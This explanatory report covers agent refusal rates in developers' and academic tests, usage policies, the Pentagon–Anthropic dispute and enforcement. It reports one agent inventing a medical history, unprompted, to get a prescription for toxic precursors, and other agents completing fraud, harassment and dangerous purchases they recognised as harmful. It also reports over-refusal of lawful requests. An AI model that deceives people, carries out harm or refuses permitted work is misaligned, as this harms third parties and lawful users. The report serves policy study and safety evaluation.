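In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy, 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as moving money between accounts. Both versions of Operator, an older agent with fewer tools, had refused more of the high-stakes financial tasks (92% and 98%).

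For a fourth kind of task, high-stakes decisions about people based on sensitive personal data, OpenAI reported only that the agent had passed all 10 manual tests. This is weak evidence, because an agent that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence, ten passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%. OpenAI would have needed 299 passes without a failure to rule out rates above 1%, and even then the conclusion would hold only if the tests resembled what people actually ask for.

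Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports larger tests. The two products are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as misuse classifiers.

| Model | Malicious coding-agent requests refused | Dual-use and harmless coding-agent requests helped | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
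|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Of the models compared, Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests as a coding agent and the most when operating a computer. A buyer who looked at only one of these results would rank the models wrongly for the other kind of work.

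The margins of error are also wide. The coding test has 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware and covert monitoring software. Anthropic ran each ten times, for 610 results, but repeating a prompt provides less information than testing a new one. The computer-use test has 112 tasks, on surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. With so few tasks, chance alone means that Mythos 5.1's true rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 78% to 91%.

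OpenAI now scores agents on "safe completions", a broader measure than refusal. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a safe completion as a run in which both the model's answer and its actions stay within policy, so an agent can pass by refusing or by doing only the harmless part of a request. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful agent requests, including requests to help with fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the test from hard cases on which its existing models had done poorly, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't give a failure rate for everyday use.

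### Nine models on real phones

The developers mostly tested their own models, but a team at Fudan University tested nine models made by other organisations. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a phone as a person would, by reading the screen, tapping and typing. They wrote 144 tasks based on six laws and regulations and 34 official or media sources describing real violations, then varied the tasks across 27 commercial apps to get 1,381.

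Harassment and abuse made up 38% of the original 144 tasks. The rest covered false information, unfair competition (such as fake reviews), social polarisation, fraud, and illegal or regulated purchases. The rules appear to be Chinese, and some go further than many countries' laws. The polarisation category, about 12% of the tasks, includes writing posts that argue against marriage or show off wealth. An agent that agreed to write them failed the test, though many people elsewhere would see no reason to refuse.

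The team measured refusal in two main ways. In the first-step test, the agent saw the phone's home screen and the request, and had to choose one action. Opening an app counted as not refusing. In the on-device test, the agent worked through the whole task on a real phone, for up to 30 steps. A person reviewed each action before it was carried out and blocked the final harmful one, such as the tap that would have sent an abusive comment. The requests were plain, with no attempt to bypass the models' refusals.

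| Model | Refused at first step (1,381 tasks) | Refused on a real phone (50 tasks) | Completed on a real phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2% | not tested | not tested |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
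| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | not tested | not tested |

(The ninth model, a smaller GUI-Owl, never refused either.)

GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all refused more often during the full task than at the first step. The two columns use different sets of tasks, but Sun and colleagues drew the 50 at random from variants of the same 144, and the increase for GPT-5.4 is far too large to be due to chance. A first-step test therefore makes some agents look more compliant than they are. How far the agent gets may also matter. In a third test, the researchers fed the agents recorded screens and stopped each run at the first departure from the recorded path. GPT-5.4 refused only 38.2% of these tasks. More than half of its runs ended before it had either refused or finished the task, so it often never reached the later screens that might have prompted a refusal.

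A late refusal is less useful than an early one because the agent may already have looked up a victim's profile or sent the first of several messages. In the on-device figures, a refusal at step twenty counts the same as one at step two.

Most models refused tasks much more reliably when the wording made the harm obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of harassment tasks at the first step but only 5.9% of those involving false information. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks. GPT-5.4 was the exception, refusing 51.3% of harassment tasks and 41.7% of fraud tasks. An insult is visible in the request, whereas much online fraud consists of sending a friendly message or posting contact details. Because these steps are ordinary, almost every agent also completed fraud tasks more often than any other category in the recorded-screen test.

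The study's title comes from a separate trial with Claude Opus 4.8. A user asked the agent to buy products that together could make a toxic substance, and one of them needed a prescription. Without being told to lie, the agent invented a medical history, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also went through with dangerous purchases in these trials without refusing at any step. These are only a handful of cases, but they show, particularly for GPT-5.4, that an overall refusal rate can be a poor guide to how an agent will respond to one dangerous request.

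### Models that recognise harm and act anyway

The models could recognize most of the tasks as harmful, so a failure to understand the harm probably doesn't fully explain the low refusal rates. Sun and colleagues asked the models to judge the 144 tasks instead of doing them. GPT-5.4 called 96.5% of them harmful. Qwen3.5-Plus identified 93.1% as harmful, though it had refused only 2.2% at the first step. GUI-Owl, which never refused a task, identified 68.8%.

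Asking whether a task is harmful may lead models to say yes, so the team included 144 harmless tasks. GUI-Owl classified all of them correctly and Qwen3.5-Plus misclassified only 0.7%, so a tendency to call tasks harmful can't alone explain their answers. The models had information about harm that they mostly didn't use when told to carry out the same tasks.

The researchers looked for the cause inside two of the small models and found a set of internal units that respond more strongly to harmful questions than to harmless ones. These units were much less active when the model was carrying out a task than when it was judging one. The researchers suggest that later training on phone tasks may have weakened the earlier safety training, or that lessons learned in question-and-answer form may not carry over fully to actions. Anthropic has seen something similar in its own models. According to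 The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, the company found kinds of misuse in tests with a graphical interface that were rare or absent in text conversations, and concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces.

Prompting an agent to use what it already knows about harm can make it refuse more often. When Sun and colleagues made Seed 2.0 Pro review its own output for harm, its refusal rate in the recorded-screen test rose from 8.3% to 95.1%. However, each task took about 2.7 times as long, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 71.6% to 67.3%. A safety reminder in the system message added less overhead, but it raised the refusal rate only to about 28% and did not raise the rates of the small open-weight models.

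### Can harmless instructions make an agent less safe?

Many deployers give agents "skills", which are reusable written instructions for a type of work, such as publishing a web page or completing an online order. Zhang and colleagues tested whether skills change how agents respond to harmful requests. They ran five models with and without skills on 316 pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful. The skills contained no malicious instructions, and the researchers did not use harmful tasks when writing them.

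On average, the skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful tasks in which the agent took a forbidden action, again by 10.3 points. The increase appeared for all five models on all three sets of tasks.

The average rise is somewhat too high for web agents, because nearly half of the pairs were simulated household tasks, such as microwaving a phone. Those tasks showed the largest rise, 15.7 points, compared with 6.1 on AgentHarm and 9.0 on a set of computer tasks. Most of the models were small, so the size of the effect in the leading agents is unknown.

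The agents took a forbidden action in 53.4% of harmful tasks when given skills that matched the request, 43.4% when given random skills from the same collection, and 39.1% when given unrelated text of the same length. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the higher rate with matching skills. In tests on one model, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills also lowered the rate.

It is less clear whether the skills made the agents more willing to do harm or only more able. An agent that tries to do harm but fails at the first step counts as safe on this measure, and better instructions would help it get further. But the researchers describe one case in which an agent refused without skills and acted with them, so willingness can change too. For one model, Qwen3-30B, 50 of the 151 harmful tasks that had been safe became unsafe, and 11 of the 165 that had been unsafe became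 safe. In 24 of those 50, the agent broke a rule but did not achieve the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them.

Deployers may not be able to rely on a refusal rate measured on the bare model once the agent has a library of instructions. Improving that library can also lead the agent to take more forbidden actions. When Zhang and colleagues refined the library over 100 rounds using feedback from harmless tasks alone, success on harmless tasks rose by another 9.6 points and forbidden actions by another 4.9.

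### Why refusal can't do the whole job

Even a model that refused every task it recognised as harmful would still have to rely on what the user says about the purpose of a dual-use request. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A model that never accepted such claims would turn away people who do have permission, because they usually can't prove it in a conversation either.

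Some harm also isn't present in any single step. Thousands of "likes" or complaints about a post from one person are manipulation, even though each one alone is ordinary use of an app. Sun and colleagues included such tasks but stated the whole aim in the request, which gave the agents a better chance to recognize the harm than they may get in practice. The Moscow procurement manager's price lists and emails to suppliers contained much less that an agent could object to.

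Training a model to refuse all doubtful requests would also block some lawful users. Agarwal and colleagues added their safety checks to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without retraining them. Recorded refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from zero to more than 90%, but refusals of the harmless versions also rose from zero, to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5. Anthropic reported the same trade-off when it released Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding-agent requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

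Checking each action just before it runs can similarly reduce success on harmless tasks. With such a check, the Qwen3-30B agent that Zhang and colleagues had equipped with skills took forbidden actions in 6.9% of harmful AgentHarm tasks instead of 30.7%, but its success on harmless tasks dropped from 79.0% to 71.9%.

Because most users are not criminals, even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many lawful requests. If a coding agent received 100,000 security-related requests, 1% of them malicious, and performed as Mythos 5.1 did in testing, it would refuse about 900 of the 1,000 malicious requests and carry out about 100. It would also fail to help with nearly 1,600 of the 99,000 lawful ones. The 1% is hypothetical, and Anthropic chose sensitive lawful prompts for its test, so the real number of people turned away could be much lower. Still, a developer may hesitate to give up even one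 percentage point of helpfulness on lawful requests to refuse several points more of the malicious ones.

Better training can ease the trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and accepting harmless ones. OpenAI's second Operator model refused more harmful tasks than the first, and its needless refusals fell from 30% to 13%. OpenAI also reports that Astra is safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones than earlier models. Sometimes, though, training that reduces needless refusals also makes a model refuse fewer harmful tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues retrained Phi-4, an overcautious small model, its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, and its refusals of harmful ones fell from 94% to 88%.

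OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, including on dual-use requests that the model would accept from others. This spares most lawful users the stricter treatment, but it depends on OpenAI having flagged the right people. It also doesn't stop someone from switching to one of the open-weight models that refused none of the phone tasks.

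## What uses of agents do the developers' policies forbid?

A person can break a developer's rules with a task that the agent completes without refusing, because the terms of service bind users to the usage policy whatever the model does. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, an automatic block also does not necessarily mean that the user has done anything wrong.

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Anthropic's is long and specific, with 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to everyone, which makes it easier for customers to tell what is banned. OpenAI's is much shorter and often covers a whole subject in a phrase, which leaves the company more room to decide later what it bans.

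Anthropic counts everyone who sends input to its models as a "user", including firms that build products on them and those firms' customers. If the box wholesaler built its ordering agent on Claude, the policy would bind both the wholesaler and the bakery owner. Anthropic also makes users responsible for what the agents they build or deploy do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a firm can't excuse itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. Anthropic makes no exception to this rule for mistakes or prompt injection, so a deployer could breach the policy without meaning any harm.

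### The two policies side by side

| Subject | What Anthropic forbids | What OpenAI forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's permission; malware; tools for attacking many systems | Breaching or damaging another's system; malicious or abusive cyber activity |
| Surveillance and profiling | Tracking people without consent; compiling dossiers in order to harass, surveil or harm | Compiling, monitoring or sharing people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation |
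| Deception | Fake personas, accounts, reviews and news outlets; hidden sponsorship; tools for such campaigns | Deceit, spam and impersonation; also political campaigning and lobbying |
| Fraud | Scams, phishing, extortion, forged documents, predatory lending | Fraud and scams |
| Weapons | Designing, making or testing weapons, including targeting software; arming drones; illegal purchases | Developing, procuring or using weapons |
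| Other services' rules | Getting round other platforms' safeguards or terms | No general ban; users may not get round OpenAI's own safeguards |

The last row matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent with a browser does much of its work on other people's websites. If a supplier's terms forbid automated ordering and the bakery owner's agent places an order anyway, she may have broken Anthropic's policy. It is unclear whether ignoring a site's terms counts as "circumventing" them or whether the agent would have to get past some barrier. OpenAI has no matching rule, although its bans on spam and on breaching other people's systems cover the worst cases.

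The companies' rules on politics have also diverged. Anthropic once banned nearly all campaign and lobbying content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deception and voter targeting, after users complained that the old rule hindered policy research and civic education. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the November version also drops the blanket ban on personalised targeting. Anthropic's rules may therefore allow a campaign to openly use an agent to write a different letter to each voter, provided it handles personal data properly. OpenAI still lists political campaigning among its forbidden uses.

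OpenAI's wording on weapons is broader than Anthropic's in one respect. On a plain reading, it forbids a licensed gun shop from having an agent reorder stock. Anthropic's policy forbids only illegal purchases, so the same order would break no obvious rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban the everyday misuse that is hardest to document. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, and Anthropic forbids submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. Both also ban fake reviews, Anthropic in its main policy and OpenAI in its rules for ChatGPT agent.

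Some open-weight models come with no list of forbidden uses. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets conditions on matters such as copyright notices and patents but doesn't restrict what people do with the software. Other developers attach lists of forbidden uses to their open models, but they can't enforce them by closing the account of someone who runs a downloaded copy.

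### What changed in autumn 2026

Anthropic published its revised Usage Policy on 8 October. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, with examples that reflect a year of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

The link between the cases and the new wording is clearest for deception. Anthropic already prohibited the fake accounts and fabricated news sites described in its September report, but the rules were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section brings them together and applies to commercial as well as political deception, so it covers both the Kenyan operator's disguised advertisements for retail brands and the same person's political tweets. It also bans building or selling tools for such campaigns, which would cover whoever used Claude to build the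 fake-account platform aimed at Malaysia.

Another clause in that section bans planting content under false pretences where search engines and AI systems will draw on it, for example through a network of supposedly independent sites that all repeat the same claim. Rijo counts this among the biggest changes for marketers. The clause also helps protect other people's agents, since an agent that compares suppliers by searching the web will read those sites.

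The weapons section of Anthropic's usage policy now explicitly covers software and components, such as targeting and fire control, and the arming of drones. Anthropic had found several attempts to develop weapons guidance or control software with Claude, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report relaying coverage by The Verge. The cases Anthropic disclosed in September included a Russian team that wrote software for attack drones and, according to Basu (2026) in *Anthropic report*, an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces.

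In the surveillance section of its policy, Anthropic now specifies that tracking includes analyzing data somebody has already collected, as the Iranian unit did when it had Claude search collected tweets for opposition accounts. Anthropic also forbids building or improving surveillance tools. This rule is relevant to cases like Lakana 360, in which the consultant used Claude to write the software and other models processed the data.

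Press coverage focused on a new ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Cornelißen considers this the least important change for companies that build on Claude, and notes that a firm's customers and lawyers can hold it to a rule once the rule is explicit. Anthropic can also now act against an account when it suspects a violation, rather than only when it learns of one.

OpenAI's revision dealt less with the kinds of misuse in the threat reports. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer rules on children and high-stakes uses, a requirement that firms get approval to offer others direct access to its models, and a fuller ban on using its models to train competing ones. The company says it bans such training because another developer can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban covers work on tasks, scores and corrections as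 well as copying answers, and it applies even to someone who never trains the resulting model.

OpenAI also wrote its approval requirement for law enforcement into the policy. The October 2025 version had required approval for national security and intelligence uses, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

### From general rules to particular actions

A ban on harassment or fraud doesn't specify which actions an agent may take. In August 2025, Anthropic added a section on hacking to its usage policy and began publishing examples of how the policy applies to agents. The help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* illustrates the policy but doesn't replace it, and its examples depend on different kinds of facts.

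One forbidden use is bulk reporting of people or content through a website's abuse system. A single report is ordinary and often useful, but hundreds can get an innocent person's account suspended. Anthropic makes no exception for good motives, so a bakery owner who told an agent to report 400 fake listings under her shop's name would seem to break the rule. She would probably do better to send the site one complaint with a list. An agent can detect bulk reporting by counting its own reports, although someone could get around this by spreading the work over several sessions or accounts.

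Whether managing several accounts is forbidden depends on the purpose. Anthropic forbids it when the aim is to evade detection or get around a platform's safeguards. A freelancer who posts for five restaurants from five accounts is doing normal work, while someone who uses five accounts to praise one restaurant is not, even though the agent may log in, write and post in much the same way for both.

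Whether an agent may use another person's stored credentials depends on whether that person has given permission. Suppose a man asks an agent to open his wife's email on a shared family computer, where her password is saved in the browser. The login works, which looks like permission to the agent, but only the couple know whether she agreed. If the agent asked, it would have only the husband's answer to rely on.

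OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (17 July 2025) forbids phishing, fake storefronts, false reviews and concealing the role of AI in an interaction. Users must be at least 18. The page probably still applies, because OpenAI had not changed it a year later and OpenAI's November update keeps other applicable policies in force.

However, the older page bans users from automating stock trading at all, whereas the November policy forbids automating high-stakes financial steps without human review. A user who checked every trade might therefore comply with the policy and still break the page's rule. The page also names only ChatGPT agent and Operator, so it is unclear whether the age limit and the trading ban apply to ChatGPT Work and dots.

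### One request from three people

A journalist might ask an agent to "collect everything public about" a city councillor whose property deals look suspicious. A fraud investigator at an insurance company might make the same request about a claimant who has signed a form agreeing to checks, and a stalker might make it about a former partner who moved away to escape him.

Anthropic's surveillance section exempts journalism unless it serves a purpose the section prohibits. This condition is awkward because investigative reporters sometimes track people without their consent, which is one of those purposes. A single search of land records and company filings is probably allowed, but it is much less clear whether a reporter may keep a daily log of a councillor's movements.

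OpenAI's policy has no exemption for journalism. Its privacy rule concerns "private or sensitive information", so published property records seem to fall outside it. But facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. One photo may show the councillor's street and another when she goes running, and OpenAI's policy leaves unclear whether a file combining them is still public information. The journalist would break both policies by having the agent sort people by sensitive traits inferred from biometric data, such as using their faces to infer their religion.

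Whether the policies allow the insurance investigator's work depends on consent. Anthropic exempts analysis that people have agreed to, giving fraud detection on a financial account as an example, and OpenAI asks for authorisation. A claimant's consent form may cover medical bills but not holiday photos, and the claimant's posts will mention friends and relatives who have not consented. If the investigator worked for the police, Anthropic would forbid her to use Claude for monitoring in the investigation, and OpenAI would require prior approval.

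Both policies forbid using an agent to stalk someone. Anthropic forbids compiling dossiers in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm a person, and OpenAI forbids harassment, intimidation and breaches of privacy.

But all three send the agent the same sentence, and its early searches may be identical. It can't tell whether the journalist has an editor, what the claimant signed, or whether a court has ordered the stalker to stay away. The stalker can claim to be a journalist, and a journalist working undercover may not want to reveal their profession.

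An agent can often identify the target, and a model may well take a councillor's public role into account. Neither company's rule on tracking or profiling distinguishes public officials from private individuals, even though the target's identity is the easiest fact to check.

The journalist's explanation would be less believable if the user later asked for the target's new address, the times she is alone at home, or a report of every new post she makes. If the agent runs continuously, reporting every new post amounts to monitoring, for which Anthropic requires consent whatever the user's motive. This makes the rule on tracking easier to apply than the rule on dossiers, where the agent or a reviewer has to work out what the user intends.

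### Who gets an exception

Anthropic's ban on hacking exempts lawful security testing if users own the system, have its owner's authorisation, or stay within the scope of a bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure scheme, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. Some of this work still triggers automatic blocks, which testers can apply to have relaxed through a verified access programme. OpenAI's policy has no such exemption, but it forbids compromising "another's" system, so a firm can test its own. A hired tester would have to argue that work done with permission is neither a breach nor malicious.

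OpenAI can also exempt individual partners from some of its rules. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exemption covers only that partner and that use. OpenAI's main example is national security and law enforcement.

In contracts with certain governments, Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A ministry can therefore be allowed to do work that is forbidden to a private company.

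In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, but it applies closer scrutiny to systems that automate much of the targeting.

OpenAI's surveillance limit applies only to a government's monitoring of people within its own jurisdiction, not to spying abroad. Much of it also depends on whether the monitoring is "unauthorized or unconstrained", and a legislature can authorise a great deal of monitoring. On the use of force, OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of a system's use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but they need not approve every action the system takes.

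### When a government rejects the limits

In 2026 the US Department of War, or Pentagon, rejected limits of this kind from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and the company refused.

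Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Besides ending a contract, the determination concerned contractors that built Claude into the department's systems.

According to Eastman (2026) in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the Pentagon's central argument is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The department also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The second argument goes beyond the contract's wording, because a company that trains a model can affect how it behaves in use.

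A democratic argument supports the same side. "Any lawful use" still leaves the limits set by law, and voters can remove lawmakers but not the managers of an AI company. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its principles leave hard choices about force and privacy to governments that are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law. But it keeps its own limits on domestic surveillance and the use of force, which are similar to the subjects on which Anthropic refused to give way.

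Anthropic's main objection in court is to the penalty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that, in its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

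The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Pentagon may be right that it should not depend on a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic may also be right that the department should have bought from another supplier without declaring Anthropic a security risk. A usage policy governs only the developer's own models, so Anthropic could keep Claude out of the uses it objected to but could not stop the department from pursuing them with another supplier's model.

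On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 procurement-security law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny, one of its arguments is that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. The panel's ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based the forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

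## How do developers enforce their usage policies?

Until late 2022, a company that wanted to build a product on OpenAI's models first had to tell OpenAI what the product would do. According to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policy, from 25 October 2022 companies could launch products that complied with the rules without waiting for approval, as long as they had submitted them for review. The changelog also records that on 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring companies to register products and said it would monitor use through both automated and manual methods. In the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a customer quoted OpenAI as saying it believed monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause less friction at the start.

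### Reviewing plans and monitoring use

A review before launch relies on what the applicant says. In its old review form, OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile, a company website, the product's main use and the features it relied on. OpenAI later let companies launch without waiting by submitting a registration form, in which it asked for about two sentences of description and a screen recording under two minutes long. Reviewers could reject a product with a forbidden purpose before it harmed anyone, but they couldn't know what customers would later ask it to do or whether the company would change it after launch.

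If the box wholesaler had applied, reviewers would have seen a harmless ordering assistant. They could not have learned from the form that a customer would later use the assistant to flood a competitor with fake orders. Monitoring can catch that customer because it covers actual requests and actions, but it can only begin once people are using the product, so some harm may occur first. Developers also learn little from monitoring about the circumstances, such as whether a security tester has a contract with the owner of the system they are testing.

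The two approaches also differ in whose privacy they affect. A review collects information about the applicant, while monitoring processes the activity of all users, the great majority of whom have done nothing wrong.

Reviewing uses in advance works particularly badly for general-purpose agents, because users choose the tasks after launch and there is no single use to describe beforehand. OpenAI still reviews a few uses this way, such as national security work.

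### From blocked websites to human investigators

The simplest controls, such as blocklists, work without the developer having to understand what the user is trying to do. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists blocklists among the company's tools, and ChatGPT's search may leave out sites that contain exposed personal data or instructions for violence. Anthropic has its outside search provider block web addresses with illegal or forbidden content, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Blocking a site requires only its address, so it intrudes fairly little on privacy, although a stored list of the sites someone tried to visit can reveal a lot. Blocklists don't prevent harm on ordinary websites, such as fake reviews posted alongside honest ones.

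Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. Enforcing them only requires counting requests, so they slow down spam and mass reporting regardless of content. They also slow down legitimate work, such as a shop updating thousands of product listings. Anthropic can throttle a particular account it suspects of misuse without slowing down other customers.

A misuse classifier is an automated check, separate from the model, that examines content and flags or blocks suspected violations. It can therefore stop a task that the model would have carried out. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a security practitioner's experience of this. During a Claude Code session on 26 September, a classifier labelled the work "cyber", Opus 5.5's answer stopped, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. In an on-screen notice, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards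 sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

According to van de Meer, who cites an Anthropic help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and content from connected accounts. Text the user has never seen can therefore trigger a block. This matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent reads far more than its user types. If the bakery owner's agent opened an email from her web host about a break-in, the classifier would check that too. The software inspects private material, but it can do so without storing the material or showing it to a person.

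Some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A wholesaler that uses the API could therefore receive a warning because of its customers' combined behaviour. OpenAI's 2022 registration form addressed part of this problem by requiring companies that wanted to launch without waiting to send an identifier for each end user. These identifiers let a developer tell one customer who makes 500 suspicious requests from 500 customers who make one each.

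To find patterns of misuse over time, developers must keep records, which intrudes on users more than checking a session as it happens. Other people may later obtain those records. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) notes that legal requests from governments and police may cover the content of users' data as well as other account records.

Human investigators can use evidence that a classifier doesn't have. Anthropic's investigators could compare GTG-20006's activity with public reports on a Russian espionage group. OpenAI's staff may also review content that its automated systems flag. Having a stranger read a user's conversations is probably the most intrusive form of enforcement for that user, but it affects far fewer people than automated checks do. Investigators may also have nothing to read when a business customer has "zero data retention", under which the developer does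 not keep the customer's data.

### Penalties, appeals and reports

Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the user's access. OpenAI has a similar range of penalties and considers the severity of the violation, any earlier ones and what the law requires. It can also act against a single piece of content, for example by preventing the user from sharing it, without closing the account.

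Bans work only if the developer can recognise a banned person who comes back. Anthropic forbids people from using a different account to get round a ban, but it needs information that links accounts, such as shared payment details, to enforce this rule. The developer therefore has a reason to keep some data about people it has banned.

A banned Anthropic user can log in and fill out an appeal form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service, and may reconsider in light of new information. Appealing can mean giving up some privacy, because the best way to explain a suspicious request may be to disclose confidential work.

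Appeals are also difficult for people who don't know what they did wrong. In April 2026, an anonymous customer complained in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that a ban had locked the organisation's administrators out of its usage and billing pages. The customer had received no reply from Anthropic and wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. This is only one side of the dispute, and the ban may have had a good reason, but without an explanation an innocent customer can't avoid repeating the mistake. Developers have a reason to withhold details, since an attacker could use a precise explanation to avoid detection. They could still tell customers which rule they suspect someone of breaking without revealing how they detected it.

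Developers report some cases to outside authorities. From January to June 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for abuse material not yet on the list of known images. Hash matching is less intrusive because it reveals nothing about files that don't match.

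Anthropic shares intelligence about hacking, fraud and spying with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves it wide discretion. Sharing can help another developer find the group responsible on its own service. But it could also harm a wrongly suspected user more than a ban would, because authorities and other companies may then suspect them too.

### What the ban figures can tell us

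Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half of the year. Its *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The number rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

An almost eightfold rise in six months doesn't mean misuse grew eightfold. The total includes people who broke the usage policy, people who broke the terms of service and people who used Claude from an unsupported country. One person can create many accounts. Better detection, more users and a campaign against mass registration would all raise the figure, and Anthropic doesn't separate these causes.

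The appeal figures give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it had overturned 1,700 of 52,000, or 3.3%, according to figures that No AI Lockout, a user campaign, took from Anthropic's website. The number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold, while the number of bans rose about eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both.

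The 42,000 overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans, but that probably underestimates the error rate, because some people with a good case won't have appealed. An error rate of 11% across all bans would mean about 1.2 million wrong bans, which is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone who registered a thousand accounts by machine. Anthropic could narrow this range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

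### Why most alarms can be false

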